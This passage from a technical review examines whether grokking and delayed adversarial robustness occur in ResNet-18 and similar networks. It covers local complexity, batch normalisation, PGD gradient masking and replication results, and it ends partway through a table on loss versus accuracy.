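The paper's examples of delayed generalisation are in other networks. One is a fully connected network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, whose starting weights the researchers multiplied by eight. Another is a transformer trained on modular addition. Humayun and colleagues also saw robustness rise in the MNIST example, and they proposed one explanation for both delayed generalisation and delayed robustness. The two are easy to confuse in their summary table, because the caption refers to delayed generalisation while the results column is about adversarial examples.

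They use one word because a test set is only one sample of the inputs a network might face. If grokking means learning to handle some set of new inputs long after fitting the training data, adversarial images could count as such a set. The weakness of this argument is that adversarial images aren't a fixed set, since Humayun and colleagues generated new ones against the current network as training went on. Accuracy on a fixed test set can rise only if the network's answers improve, but accuracy under attack can also rise because the attack has stopped working.

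### Local complexity and the migration of linear regions

Humayun and colleagues also measured a property of the network that does not depend on an attack. Most layers in a ResNet are followed by a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from such parts is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into many regions, and within each region ω the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant:

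f(x) = A_ω x + b_ω.

The borders between regions are the places where the input to some neuron's ReLU crosses zero. Local complexity is an estimate of how many of these borders pass close to a given image. Counting them exactly is impractical for a large network, so the researchers used an approximation:

1. Choose 25 random directions at right angles to one another, and move a short distance r from the image both ways along each. This gives 50 points surrounding the image.
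2. Pass the points through the first layer. Count the neurons whose input is positive for some of the points and negative for others, because their borders must cut through the neighbourhood.
3. Pass the points on to the next layer, count again, and add up the counts over all layers.

For example, if the input is (1, 1), with two directions and r = 0.1, the surrounding points are (1.1, 1), (0.9, 1), (1, 1.1) and (1, 0.9). A neuron that computes 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.95 gives 0.25, −0.15, −0.05 and 0.15 at these points. The signs differ, so it adds one to the count. A neuron that computes x₁ + x₂ − 1 is positive at all four points, so it adds nothing.

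The researchers usually set the distance to r = 0.005, but used r = 0.0001 for the Imagenette ResNet. The neighbourhood can become distorted as it passes through the layers, but they found little distortion below about 0.014. On a small fully connected network, the approximation followed the same trend as an exact count.

Local complexity typically went through three phases. It first fell, although this phase depended on the starting weights and was sometimes absent. It then rose, generally until the network had fitted its training set. Finally, it fell again while robust accuracy rose. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 followed this pattern, and its second fall started after test accuracy had converged.

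Humayun and colleagues call the last phase "region migration". They propose that the borders move away from the images and gather near the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes from one class to another. In the MNIST network with enlarged starting weights, they counted the regions in flat, equal-area slices of input space. Two slices near the decision boundary contained about 123,000 and 88,000 regions, and two slices away from it contained about 33,000 and 32,000. They did not draw such slices for a ResNet. The ResNet-18 evidence shows only that borders became sparser around the images, so where the borders went is inferred from smaller networks. Humayun and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no theory of why the migration happens or why it happens so late.

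Large linear regions don't make a network robust unless the slopes within them are small relative to the gaps between class scores. Suppose the score for the correct class exceeds the score for another by 5, and the difference between them is linear near the image. If the slopes of that difference with respect to the pixel values add up to 1,000 in absolute size, changing every pixel value by 0.005 can close the gap. The image is then easy to attack, even if the linear region extends much further.

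*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) supplies part of this missing link. Patel and Montúfar define a related version of local complexity and prove that it limits the network's average slope around the data. The limit also depends on how strongly later layers can amplify a change, so a fall in local complexity does not guarantee a matching fall in slope. They also independently observed the late drop in local complexity alongside rising robust accuracy. They used a four-layer fully connected network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, so this supports the general pattern more than the ResNet result.

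### Batch normalisation and other changes to the network

Humayun and colleagues list three changes they made to the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. One was raising the batch size from 64 to 512, which made robust accuracy rise earlier. They attribute this to less noise in the training steps. Each step then uses eight times as many images, however, so a rise after fewer steps may not mean fewer passes through the data. Another change, widening the network from 16 to 64 filters, also made robust accuracy rise earlier. The standard width is 64, so the effect does not depend on the network being unusually narrow.

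The third change was to put batch normalisation back. Delayed robustness then either did not occur or came much later. A finite training run cannot distinguish these two outcomes, but both are evidence against the effect being common in ResNet-18 as normally trained, since the standard network has batch normalisation after every convolution. A smaller convolutional network gave the same result on CIFAR-10. In a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation trained on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity kept rising and the researchers saw no sign of migration.

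They explain this by where the borders lie. Before its learned rescaling and shift, batch normalisation subtracts from each neuron's input the average over the current batch. If z is the values entering a layer and w is a neuron's weights, the neuron's border is then the set of points where w · z equals that average. Of all parallel borders, this one has the smallest mean squared distance to the batch. Batch normalisation therefore keeps pulling borders towards the data, which works against migration.

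Van den Beemt and colleagues offer a different explanation, that networks without batch normalisation only appear robust because the PGD attack fails. Every skip connection in a ResNet adds to the numbers passing through it, so without normalisation they can grow rapidly with depth. The final scores become enormous, and PGD stops working for numerical reasons. Normalisation keeps the scores smaller, so the attack still works.

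Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, left batch normalisation out of their ResNet-18 but kept layer normalisation, which does not depend on the batch, in their transformers. The transformers still became robust late in training, when tested with an attack stronger than PGD but limited to very small changes to the input. So normalisation does not always prevent late robustness, though transformers are only a partial comparison for ResNet-18.

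Weight decay also affects delayed robustness differently from grokking on arithmetic. In arithmetic tasks, raising weight decay within the workable range usually makes generalisation happen sooner. Humayun and colleagues found that raising it from 0 to 1 delayed robustness in a fully connected network on MNIST. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, raising it could speed up or delay region migration, depending on the amount. The MNIST result fits the numerical account, since weight decay limits how much the scores grow.

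### Was the attack strong enough?

Accuracy under PGD is only an upper limit on true robustness, because the attack can miss a change within the allowed radius that would fool the network.

The attack may take too few steps. Ten steps of 0.0156 can move a pixel value at most 0.156 from where it starts, which is less than the two largest radii, 0.16 and 0.20. If the attack starts from the original image, it never reaches either limit, so the attacks at 0.16 and 0.20 are identical. Starting from a random point within the radius would let some values reach the limit, but the paper does not mention a random start. The robust accuracy it reports at radius 0.20 may therefore come from a weaker attack than that radius allows.

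This problem cannot explain the main result, because PGD reaches a radius of 0.03 in two steps and 0.06 in four. The original MNIST experiments used 100 steps, and van den Beemt and colleagues reproduced their late rise with only ten, so the number of steps seems to have made little difference there.

Hidden gradients are a more serious problem. The usual loss for classifiers depends on probabilities, which the network computes by taking exponentials of its scores. If the score for the correct class exceeds every other score by 110, each wrong class gets a probability of about e^−110, or 10^−48. That is too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic to store, so the computer rounds it to zero, and the loss and its gradient also become exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, so it leaves the image unchanged and the network appears to have withstood the attack.

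An image can have a large gap between its scores and still be close to the decision boundary. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes every gap ten times as large but changes none of its answers, including those on adversarial images. The network is exactly as robust as before, but much harder to attack with ordinary PGD. This attack uses only the sign of each gradient, so small gradients are less of a problem than rounding errors that destroy the sign.

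*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reported that near-zero loss hides gradients in many conventionally trained networks, and that the problem is worse without weight decay. For a simple CIFAR-10 network attacked with PGD at a radius of 4/255, correcting for it lowered measured robust accuracy by 0.19% with weight decay and 0.87% without. These effects are small, so hidden gradients alone would not make an ordinary network look highly robust. But the 2024 ResNet-18s had no weight decay or batch normalisation and were trained long after they had fitted the data, and all three conditions encourage very large scores.

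Humayun and colleagues have two good replies. First, their appendix reports a test with AutoAttack, a group of attacks that includes methods less sensitive to the size of the scores and one that uses no gradients. Robust accuracy rose late under this attack too, but the caption doesn't give the network or the radius, so we can't tell from these results what happened in ResNet-18. Second, computing local complexity requires no loss, labels or attack, so its late fall cannot be an artefact of PGD. The fall suggests that something in the network really did change, but it doesn't show that the change made the network robust at the radii they tested.

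### The 2026 replication

Van den Beemt and colleagues tested this directly, using PGD code and some help from the original authors. They used the same script to build a ResNet-18 with 16 filters and no batch normalisation, and trained it on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for a million steps. They attacked the network at radius 0.06, first with PGD and then with a stronger method.

For networks trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, the stronger attack was ScaledPGD, which they designed for hidden gradients. Before computing the loss, it shrinks all the scores by a common factor so that the largest gap between any two is at most 20. Since e^−20 is about 2 × 10^−9, the computer can store the probabilities and the attack has a gradient to follow. Shrinking the scores does not change which class has the highest one, so an image that fools the rescaled network also fools the original.

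They trained two more networks with mean squared error, a loss without these exponentials, and attacked them with AutoAttack+, an extended version of AutoAttack. The four ResNet-18 runs gave the following results.

| Loss and training method | Robust accuracy under PGD | Under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 32-bit arithmetic | Large, sudden late rise | Practically none |
| Cross-entropy, 64-bit arithmetic | Similar rise, but later | Practically none |
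| Mean squared error, Adam | Small, noisy rise | Practically none |
| Mean squared error, AMSGrad | Smaller and steadier than with Adam | Practically none |

The first row is close to the 2024 result, so the original observation is reproducible. But the apparent robustness disappeared when the attack had access to the gradient. Using 64-bit arithmetic, which can store much smaller numbers, delayed the rise but did not prevent it, because the scores kept growing until they exceeded that range too.

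AMSGrad, in the last row, is a modified version of Adam. Adam divides each step by a running average of the size of recent gradients, plus a tiny constant δ that prevents division by zero. When gradients stay very small for a long time, this division keeps the steps large. With a steady gradient of 10^−6 and the usual δ = 10^−8, Adam takes 99% of a full-sized step. With δ = 10^−4, it would take about 1%. AMSGrad instead divides by the largest running average so far, so a long run of small gradients cannot inflate the steps.

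This made a clear difference in fully connected networks trained with mean squared error on 1,000 MNIST images. With ordinary Adam, the loss became unstable, robust accuracy under PGD rose, and many neurons "died" (output zero for every training image). Local complexity around the training images began its late fall at about the time the loss became unstable. With AMSGrad, the loss stayed stable, local complexity rose and levelled out, and delayed robustness did not appear. In the cross-entropy version, switching to 64-bit arithmetic likewise removed the instability and the late rise in robust accuracy.

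These results weaken the second reply above. At least in small networks, local complexity does fall late in training, but the fall depends on training being unstable, so not every network will eventually show it. Van den Beemt and colleagues did not report local complexity for their ResNets, so it is unclear whether the same holds there.

The MNIST networks also provide some evidence of real robustness, because those with unstable training kept part of their robust accuracy under the stronger attacks. Van den Beemt and colleagues suggest that still stronger attacks might remove it, or that sudden jumps in the loss may push a network towards a simpler solution with fewer active neurons. If the second suggestion is right, some delayed robustness in small networks is a real improvement.

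The replication is strong evidence against the 2024 claim for ResNet-18 at radius 0.06. Its main limits are that only the MNIST experiments were repeated with different random seeds and that the ResNet tests used a single radius. It also predicts that modern networks with skip connections and normalisation will not show delayed robustness, which is a large extrapolation from four runs of one architecture.

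### Robustness to much smaller changes

Fahradyan and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other side. They trained a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, using Adam, cross-entropy loss and no weight decay, and tested it with AutoAttack to rule out hidden gradients. Robust accuracy still rose late, while local complexity fell.

Their radius was 0.0025, 24 times smaller than 0.06. That is less than two-thirds of one level on a scale of 255 brightness levels, so saving the altered image as an ordinary image file could round the change away. Resistance to changes this small is a real but very modest property of the network.

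The two findings are compatible, because a late but small increase in the distance to the decision boundary would produce both. For example, if the smallest change that fools the network on an image grows from 0.002 to 0.004 during training, the image becomes robust in Fahradyan and colleagues' test but fails van den Beemt and colleagues' test throughout.

Fahradyan and colleagues connect the increase to "massive activations", a few values inside the network that grow far larger than the rest. In their ResNet-18, these reached about 15,000. They prove, for a simplified network with skip connections, that a large enough activation can push an image's internal representation away from the borders between linear regions, if the activation dominates the representation and the weights do not cancel it. In a small image transformer, setting the four largest activations to zero raised local complexity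 from 48 to 62 and reduced the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack from 40% to 22%. Setting four random activations to zero had almost no effect. This supports a causal role for the large activations, though accuracy without an attack also fell, from 72% to 59%. Fahradyan and colleagues report no such test for ResNet-18, and they do not know why the large activations appear.

An experiment at an intermediate radius gives contrary evidence. In *GrokAlign*, which shares all three of the 2024 paper's authors, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional network without skip connections on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images and tested it with AutoAttack at 4/255, or about 0.016. With weight decay alone, robust accuracy declined as training continued, even though the run lasted 36,000 steps, or about 9,000 passes through the training set. Robust accuracy improved when they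 added a penalty on how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its inputs. The improvement therefore came from an explicit training objective, not from long training alone.

| Source | Network | Attack | Radius | Robust accuracy late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humayun and colleagues | ResNet-18 | PGD | 0.03–0.20 | Rises |
| Van den Beemt and colleagues | ResNet-18 | ScaledPGD or AutoAttack+ | 0.06 | Practically none |
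| Walker and colleagues | Convolutional network | AutoAttack | 0.016 | Falls with weight decay alone |
| Fahradyan and colleagues | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 0.0025 | Rises |

The networks in this table differ in their loss, training data and use of weight decay as well as in the attack, so the radius may not account for all the disagreement. A direct test would be to save copies of one ResNet-18 throughout a long run and attack each copy with AutoAttack at several radii between 0.0025 and 0.06. Repeating this with different random seeds would show how far the decision boundary moves and whether it moves late. Even a large movement would not answer the original question about ResNet-18, because all these attacks start from photographs the network had already learned to classify.

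## Do depth and skip connections prevent grokking?

Neither depth nor skip connections prevent grokking on modular arithmetic, the task on which shallow networks grok most readily. A 48-layer transformer with skip connections has grokked on this task, so 18 layers and eight skip connections cannot by themselves explain why a ResNet-18 shows no delay in generalizing on photographs. Depth does affect which training settings work, so a deep network trained with settings that suit a shallow one can appear unable to grok.

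### Depth in fully connected networks

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) trained fully connected networks (MLPs) of three depths on addition modulo 97, using 20% of the pairs (1,882 of 9,409) for training. Each run lasted up to 400,000 steps, and both accuracy thresholds were 99%. In the reference run, test accuracy stayed at about 20% before it jumped. This is well above the 1% expected by chance, probably because the network adds its representations of a and b, so it gets a + b right whenever b + a is in the training set.

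| Depth | Design | Runs that grokked | Mean delay in those runs (steps) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Plain, width 256 | 4 of 5 | 72,000 | 85,536 |
| 4 | Plain, width 256 | 0 of 5 | None | None |
| 8 | Skip connections and layer normalisation, width 512 | 3 of 5 | 33,333 | 12,858 |

A single run with a delay of 210,000 steps accounts for the large mean and spread at depth 2. The other three delays average 26,000 steps, which is close to the figure for depth 8. Among the networks that grokked, there is therefore no sign that depth lengthens the delay.

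Manir and Rupa concluded that deeper networks need stabilising, and that skip connections and layer normalisation (which rescales the activations separately for each example) provide it. Their depth-8 network differed from the depth-4 one in these two features, but it was also twice as wide, and they trained it with gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient at each step. They did not train a plain eight-layer network or a four-layer one with skip connections, so the comparison cannot show which change helped. There were also few runs. If the depth-4 and depth-8 networks were equally likely to grok, all three successes would fall at depth 8 about one time in twelve.

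### Why the four-layer networks failed

The same paper has better evidence about the failure at depth 4. Manir and Rupa also trained five plain four-layer networks with a width of 512, a learning rate of 0.03 instead of 0.01, and a weight decay of 0.0005 instead of 0.002. All five grokked, with a mean delay of 45,600 steps and a standard deviation of only 5,550. They had no skip connections or normalisation, so a four-layer network needs neither to grok.

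The original four-layer networks seem never to have memorised the training set. The results list no memorisation time for any of the five. The paper first suggests that these networks were stuck in a memorising solution, but later attributes the failure to weight decay so strong that they could not memorise at all. The second explanation fits the results much better, particularly a sweep of weight decay in the wider four-layer network:

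| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | Memorised but did not generalise |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | Did not memorise |
| 0.005 | 0 of 3 | Did not memorise |

The original networks used a weight decay of 0.002, which is on the wrong side of this threshold. In the three rows where every run grokked, the delay multiplied by the weight decay stays between 22 and 26. The delay is therefore roughly proportional to 1/λ, as it is in much shallower models, so the four-layer network behaved normally once it could memorise.

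The choice of activation function, the nonlinearity between layers, also mattered. The failing networks used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. With the same depth, width, learning rate and weight decay, two of five networks grokked with ReLU and three of five with tanh, an S-shaped function. The delays were long, averaging about 266,000 steps for ReLU and 243,000 for tanh. Still, these results show that four plain layers do not by themselves prevent grokking, even at the original settings.

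Part of the depth claim still holds. The depth-2 and depth-4 networks in the first experiment had the same width, learning rate and weight decay, but only the depth-2 networks memorised. A likely reason is that a plain network's output depends on the product of its layers. Counting the input and output weights, the depth-2 network has four weight matrices in a row and the depth-4 network has six. If weight decay shrinks each matrix by 20%, the signal falls to about 41% of its original size in the depth-2 network and 26% in the depth-4 network. This makes it harder for the deeper network to produce the large outputs that memorisation requires.

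Skip connections should help because they carry part of the signal past the shrinking layers. The depth-8 networks memorised at a weight decay of 0.002, while plain four-layer networks of the same width did not, so the extra width alone probably doesn't explain their success. The normalisation, the clipping or the lower learning rate could still explain it. Isolating the effect of the skip connections would require comparing networks with and without them at the same depth and width, and at several strengths of weight decay.

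### A transformer against a plain network

Manir and Rupa also compared a one-layer transformer, which has skip connections and layer normalisation, with the plain four-layer MLP. All ten runs grokked. The mean delay was 50,800 steps for the transformer and 45,600 for the MLP, a ratio of 1.11. The transformer's delays varied much more, with a standard deviation of 22,565 steps compared with 5,550 for the MLP.

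The paper describes the transformer and the MLP as having matched hyperparameters, but they used different optimisers. The transformer used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, which together shrink the weights by 0.1% per step. The MLP used gradient descent with momentum, and its settings shrink the weights by only about 0.015% per step, including the effect of momentum. The near-tie could therefore come from two differences that cancel out.

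Tuning weight decay separately for each network changed the ratio to 1.90, which Manir and Rupa treat as their definitive comparison. The change came entirely from the MLP, whose mean delay fell to 26,800 steps. The transformer's mean stayed at 50,800 steps, while its already large standard deviation rose to 38,745. Neither ratio isolates the effect of skip connections, because the networks also differ in depth, attention, normalisation and how they combine the two input numbers. But the comparison does show that networks with and without skip connections can both have long delays on the same task.

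### Deeper transformers

Transformers allow a cleaner test of depth because they keep the same skip connections as layers are added. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, trained transformers without normalisation on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the data for training. They trained 25 networks at each of two depths, one for each combination of five random data splits and five random starts.

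Only 8 of the 25 one-layer networks passed 95% test accuracy within 50,000 steps, compared with all 25 two-layer networks. If we count each failure as 50,000 steps, the average time was about 46,000 steps for one layer and 18,400 for two. This is the opposite of what we would expect if depth prevented grokking, although the second layer also adds weights, so the comparison does not separate depth from size. In a separate sweep of 1 to 12 layers and 16 layers, networks of this design still generalised at the greater depths.

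The deeper networks were less stable afterwards. Of the 25 two-layer networks, 22 fell back to 95% or lower at some later check, although 23 were above 95% at the end. None of the eight successful one-layer networks fell back, but they had less time to do so. So a deep network tested only at the end of a run could be in a temporary dip.

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, found a similar trend on multiplication modulo 97. Transformers with one, two and four layers generalised after 5,000, 3,700 and 3,600 steps. Each figure comes from a single run, and one-layer networks with other random starts took between 4,200 and 5,900 steps, so the difference is only suggestive.

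The deepest example is a 48-layer transformer in the style of GPT-2, which Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained on four arithmetic operations modulo 97 in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*. It had skip connections and layer normalisation, and its training data was half of each operation's table. It memorised that data by about step 1,000, and its test accuracy rose between then and step 100,000. A two-layer network showed the same long plateau followed by a jump. The 48-layer network was far larger than a ResNet-18, though the paper is inconsistent about its size. The stated dimensions imply about 150 million weights, but one passage mentions 1.5 billion.

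Zhang and colleagues then tested which layers the trained network used by bypassing attention in chosen layers, leaving the skip connections to carry the signal. Accuracy collapsed when they bypassed attention in the early or late layers but hardly changed when they did so in layers 16 to 31. A related analysis suggested that the network made little use of about 40 of its 48 layers. Skip connections make this possible because weight decay can shrink a block's correction until the block has almost no effect. A deep network with skip connections can therefore learn a solution that a shallow network could also have learned.

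Arithmetic may be unusually easy for deep networks to grok because it needs only a few layers. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) found that depth could hurt on language tasks, such as turning statements into questions. The late improvement was on sentences that required the network to follow grammatical structure. Among transformers with 2 to 10 layers, those of intermediate depth usually improved late, while the shallowest and deepest rarely or never did. Depth evidently mattered even though all of them had skip connections. However, this test measured whether a network applied a rule to a different kind of sentence, whereas the arithmetic test set contains the same kind of example as the training set.

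### What layer normalisation changes

Layer normalisation can shorten the delay, but its effect depends on where it is. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, kept a transformer at one layer and moved the normalisation between its parts. They trained it on addition modulo 113:

- Normalising the input to the fully connected part gave the fastest generalisation.
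- Normalising every input to the attention part was only slightly faster than no normalisation.
- Normalising only the inputs that determine where attention goes prevented generalisation within 10,000 epochs.

Singh and colleagues traced the first effect to a shortcut in which the fully connected part uses the length of the activation vector, as well as its direction, to help fit the training examples. They measured this by rescaling the activations to length 1 and recalculating the training loss. In a network without normalisation, the loss after rescaling rose while the network was memorising and fell as it generalised, so the network relied on length at first and later stopped. Normalisation removes most of this shortcut from the start.

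A stricter constraint can remove the delay. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026) compares ordinary layer normalisation with a design that rescales the activations to length 1 after every skip connection and also normalises the output weights. On addition modulo 113, all ten networks with ordinary layer normalisation grokked, after an average of 54,160 epochs. With the stricter design and no weight decay, the average was 2,480 epochs, and training and test accuracy rose together.

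The same constraint was harmful on another task, composing permutations of five objects. Eight of ten networks grokked with ordinary layer normalisation, but none did with the strict version, although those networks memorised the training set. Hampton and colleagues found a similar failure in deeper networks. A version of the strict design that also started with some useful features generalised quickly in all ten one-layer runs and nine of ten two-layer runs, but in none of the runs with 10, 11, 12 or 16 layers. Changing the skip path can thus eliminate the delay or prevent generalisation, even though ordinary skip connections do neither.

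Normalisation also changes how other settings affect the delay. When Truong and colleagues held the size of one group of weights above its usual value in a transformer with layer normalisation, the delay at most roughly doubled. Without normalisation, the total weight norm again had a strong effect. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising the learning rate relative to the size of the weights was enough to produce grokking in a network without layer normalisation. A network with layer normalisation also needed weight decay on the normalisation layers' learned scales. Batch normalisation has learned scales too, so whether a ResNet groks could depend on whether its training recipe applies weight decay to them.

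### Deep networks on MNIST

In *Deep Grokking*, the earliest study of grokking in deep networks, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi concluded that deeper networks are more prone to grokking, which is almost the opposite of Manir and Rupa's conclusion. They trained fully connected networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers on MNIST. The networks were 400 units wide and had no skip connections. To produce any delay in generalization, they multiplied the starting weights by eight and used a small weight decay of 0.01.

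With 5,000 training images, both training and test accuracy rose later in the deeper networks. The grokking delay is longer only if the gap between these two rises is larger, and the paper shows the curves without measuring that gap.

The enlarged starting weights are a more serious confound. Fan and colleagues multiplied every layer's weights by eight, starting from a standard initialisation that shrinks the signal to about 40% at each ReLU layer. The signal therefore grows about 3.3 times per layer. By this rough calculation, the 12-layer networks started with outputs about 13,000 times as large as those of the 4-layer networks. Large starting outputs favour lazy training, which can itself delay generalisation, so the effect the paper attributes to depth may come largely from these larger outputs.

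With 7,000 images, the 4-layer network showed no significant grokking. In the 8- and 12-layer networks, test accuracy rose with training accuracy, levelled off, and then rose again after the network had fitted its training set. The first plateau was lower in the 12-layer network, and both rises came later. The second rise is a late improvement, but it doesn't meet the strict definition of grokking because much of the generalisation came during the first. The second rise depended on weight decay as well as depth. In a further test with 5,000 images, test accuracy rose in two stages with a weight decay of 0.05, late with 0.01, and without delay with 0.005.

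Fan and colleagues linked these changes to feature rank, the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary. When a network grokked, its feature ranks began to fall at about the time test accuracy began to rise. In the two-stage runs, the ranks fell, rose during the first improvement and fell again during the second. But the total weight norm followed almost the same path in runs that generalised very differently. The researchers suggested that rank is the better indicator of generalisation.

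Fan and colleagues also found that the final layers compressed the features most, and that deeper networks had more of these low-rank layers. With 5,000 images, the 4-layer network had one, the 8-layer network had three and the 12-layer network had six. They suggested that this long run of low-rank layers might cause the more pronounced grokking, but they did not test that by changing the rank directly.

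Later work on modular arithmetic makes rank look like a less dependable signal. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, measured the effective rank of the weights that represent the input numbers, which counts directions according to how much they contribute. In fully connected networks, effective rank kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after test accuracy jumped. In a transformer, the share of the drop that came before the jump was 87% without layer normalisation and 25% with it. The timing of the drop in rank therefore depends on the architecture, and a rank measured at the moment of grokking can be far from its final value.

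Low rank does not guarantee generalisation either. *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh, 2026) compared ways of regularising a fully connected network on arithmetic modulo 97. The version that never generalised had an effective rank of 135 out of 512. The other four generalised with ranks between 378 and 443, and the fastest had the highest rank. These studies measured rank in different ways and in different parts of the network, so they don't overturn the MNIST observation. They do show that falling rank is not a general explanation of grokking.

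### What carries over to ResNet-18

The transformer results are the most relevant to ResNet-18 because transformers also have skip connections. These results make it unlikely that depth or skip connections alone would stop a ResNet-18 from grokking on a suitable task. But if the network doesn't grok in one setting, weight decay could have been too strong for it to memorise the training data, or too weak to produce grokking before the run ended. The experiment therefore needs to test several strengths of weight decay and record memorisation time separately.

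The results for layer normalisation transfer less easily to ResNet-18, which uses batch normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales each example separately, which removes differences between examples in the overall size of their activations. Batch normalisation applies the same rescaling to every example in the batch, so an example with unusually large activations can keep them. ResNet-18 may therefore still have the shortcut that Singh and colleagues identified. None of these experiments used a convolutional network, so convolution, batch normalisation or the photographs ResNet-18 usually trains on could still shorten or remove the delay.

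## Why do ordinary image tasks show no clear gap?

By the time a ResNet has memorised a set of photographs, it has usually learned much of what it needs to classify new ones. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained thousands of ResNets on CIFAR-10, many with deliberately poor settings. In their detailed results for a nine-layer ResNet, average accuracy on held-out images was never below 58% when the network first fitted its training set, compared with 10% for chance. Accuracy often rose by a few more points afterwards, but not from a plateau near chance.

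### Features that photographs share

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) describes grokking tasks as "sparse", meaning that a model's loss on one example can change independently of its loss on the others. A network can memorise that 60 + 50 equals 13 modulo 97 without getting any better at 12 + 31. With photographs, by contrast, a training step that strengthens a wheel-detecting filter to fit one picture of a truck also helps with other trucks, including those in the test set.

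Gning and Dohmatob treat fitting the training data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy as three separate events. In modular arithmetic, a network can fit the training data long before it reaches high test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the network starts learning useful features in the first few epochs, while it still gets many training images wrong, so training and test accuracy rise together.

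Convolution extends this benefit to every part of the image, whereas a fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel and must learn to recognise a wheel anew in each position. The average pooling near the end of ResNet-18 then discards most of the remaining information about position. These assumptions suit photographs but don't help with a table of arbitrary symbols, where neighbouring inputs have nothing in common.

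Training set size may also matter. CIFAR-10's 50,000 images may be far above the critical size in the circuit-efficiency theory, in which case any delay in generalization should be short. But that theory leaves out partial rules, and many such rules can be used to classify photographs. For example, labelling every image with a blue background as an aeroplane produces many errors but is still more accurate than guessing.

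### Measured learning curves

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that grokking conflicts with what is usually seen in large-scale deep learning, where test curves closely follow training curves. Several sets of measurements support this for image classifiers.

The most extensive come from D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2025), in *Implicit Bias Produces Neural Scaling Laws in Learning Curves*. They trained a simple convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, continuing until test error levelled off or began to rise. They plotted the error against λ, a measure of the network's weights based on how far each layer can stretch its input. Without weight decay, λ grew throughout training. Early in training, the test error ε followed

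ε = k₁λ^(−γ₁) + q₁,

where k₁, γ₁ and q₁ are constants fitted to each combination of network and dataset. The error therefore fell steadily from the start. Curves for different training-set sizes followed the same path at first, and those for smaller sets left it sooner, by flattening or turning upwards. A grokking curve would do the opposite, staying flat near chance and then dropping.

More data also helped gradually. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, the lowest test error fell roughly as the number of training images to the power −0.56, so doubling the data cut the error by about a third. D'Amico and colleagues expect the error to stay near chance with very few images, and it approaches a floor with very many, so the trend holds only between these extremes. Modular addition has a much sharper data threshold, below which the network never learns the rule. However, the curves are plotted against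 λ, which doesn't show how many epochs each stage took, and the runs stopped once test error had saturated or risen, so these results cannot rule out a much later improvement.

*Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) uses measurements of the weights to divide training runs into stages. On grokking tasks, runs could take different routes through these stages. But all 40 runs of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 took the same route, and learning was smooth regardless of the random seed.

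Final accuracies also leave little room for a large late rise. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) reports results for 216 ResNets with 32 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates and two kinds of normalisation. Test accuracy ranged from 83% to 93.5% and was 6 to 13.5 points below training accuracy. Even if all these networks had later closed the gap completely, none would have risen from chance to high accuracy.

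### Augmentation slows memorisation

Standard recipes for CIFAR-10 use data augmentation, which alters the training images at random. A common version pads each image by four pixels on every side, cuts out a 32 × 32 square and flips it left to right half the time. With 9 × 9 positions for the square and two orientations, each image has 162 versions. In a 200-epoch run, each version appears only about once on average.

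To fit the training set, the network now has to classify all these versions correctly, which makes it harder to rely on the exact pixels of one photograph. Das and colleagues measured how much this slows fitting in a nine-layer ResNet. With Adam and batches of 128 images, training accuracy took 72 to 84 epochs to reach 99.5% with augmentation and roughly 15 to 26 without it.

Augmentation also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy. In a slow run with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and large starting weights, training accuracy was 99.5% and test accuracy 58.6% without augmentation. With augmentation, training accuracy fell to 76.2% and test accuracy rose to 72.7%.

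Trained with a standard recipe (augmentation, weight decay, momentum and a learning rate of 0.1), the same ResNet fitted its training set only around epoch 166 of 200, and its test accuracy was 94.2%. The remaining 34 or so epochs were too few to show a long grokking delay, even if the network were capable of one.

### When loss and accuracy disagree

Someone who plots only the loss may still see what looks like grokking. Ziming Liu's *Grokking in loss doesn't necessarily imply grokking in accuracy* gives an example. The experiment used 28 × 28 pixel images in ten classes, each class a smooth Gaussian blob in its own part of the image. The network kept ResNet-18's layout of two blocks in each of four stages but started with 8 filters per layer instead of 64. Liu trained it for 100 steps with Adam and no weight decay, using all 512 training images at every step, and tested it on another 512.

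| Noise level | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fell clearly later than training loss | No significant delay |
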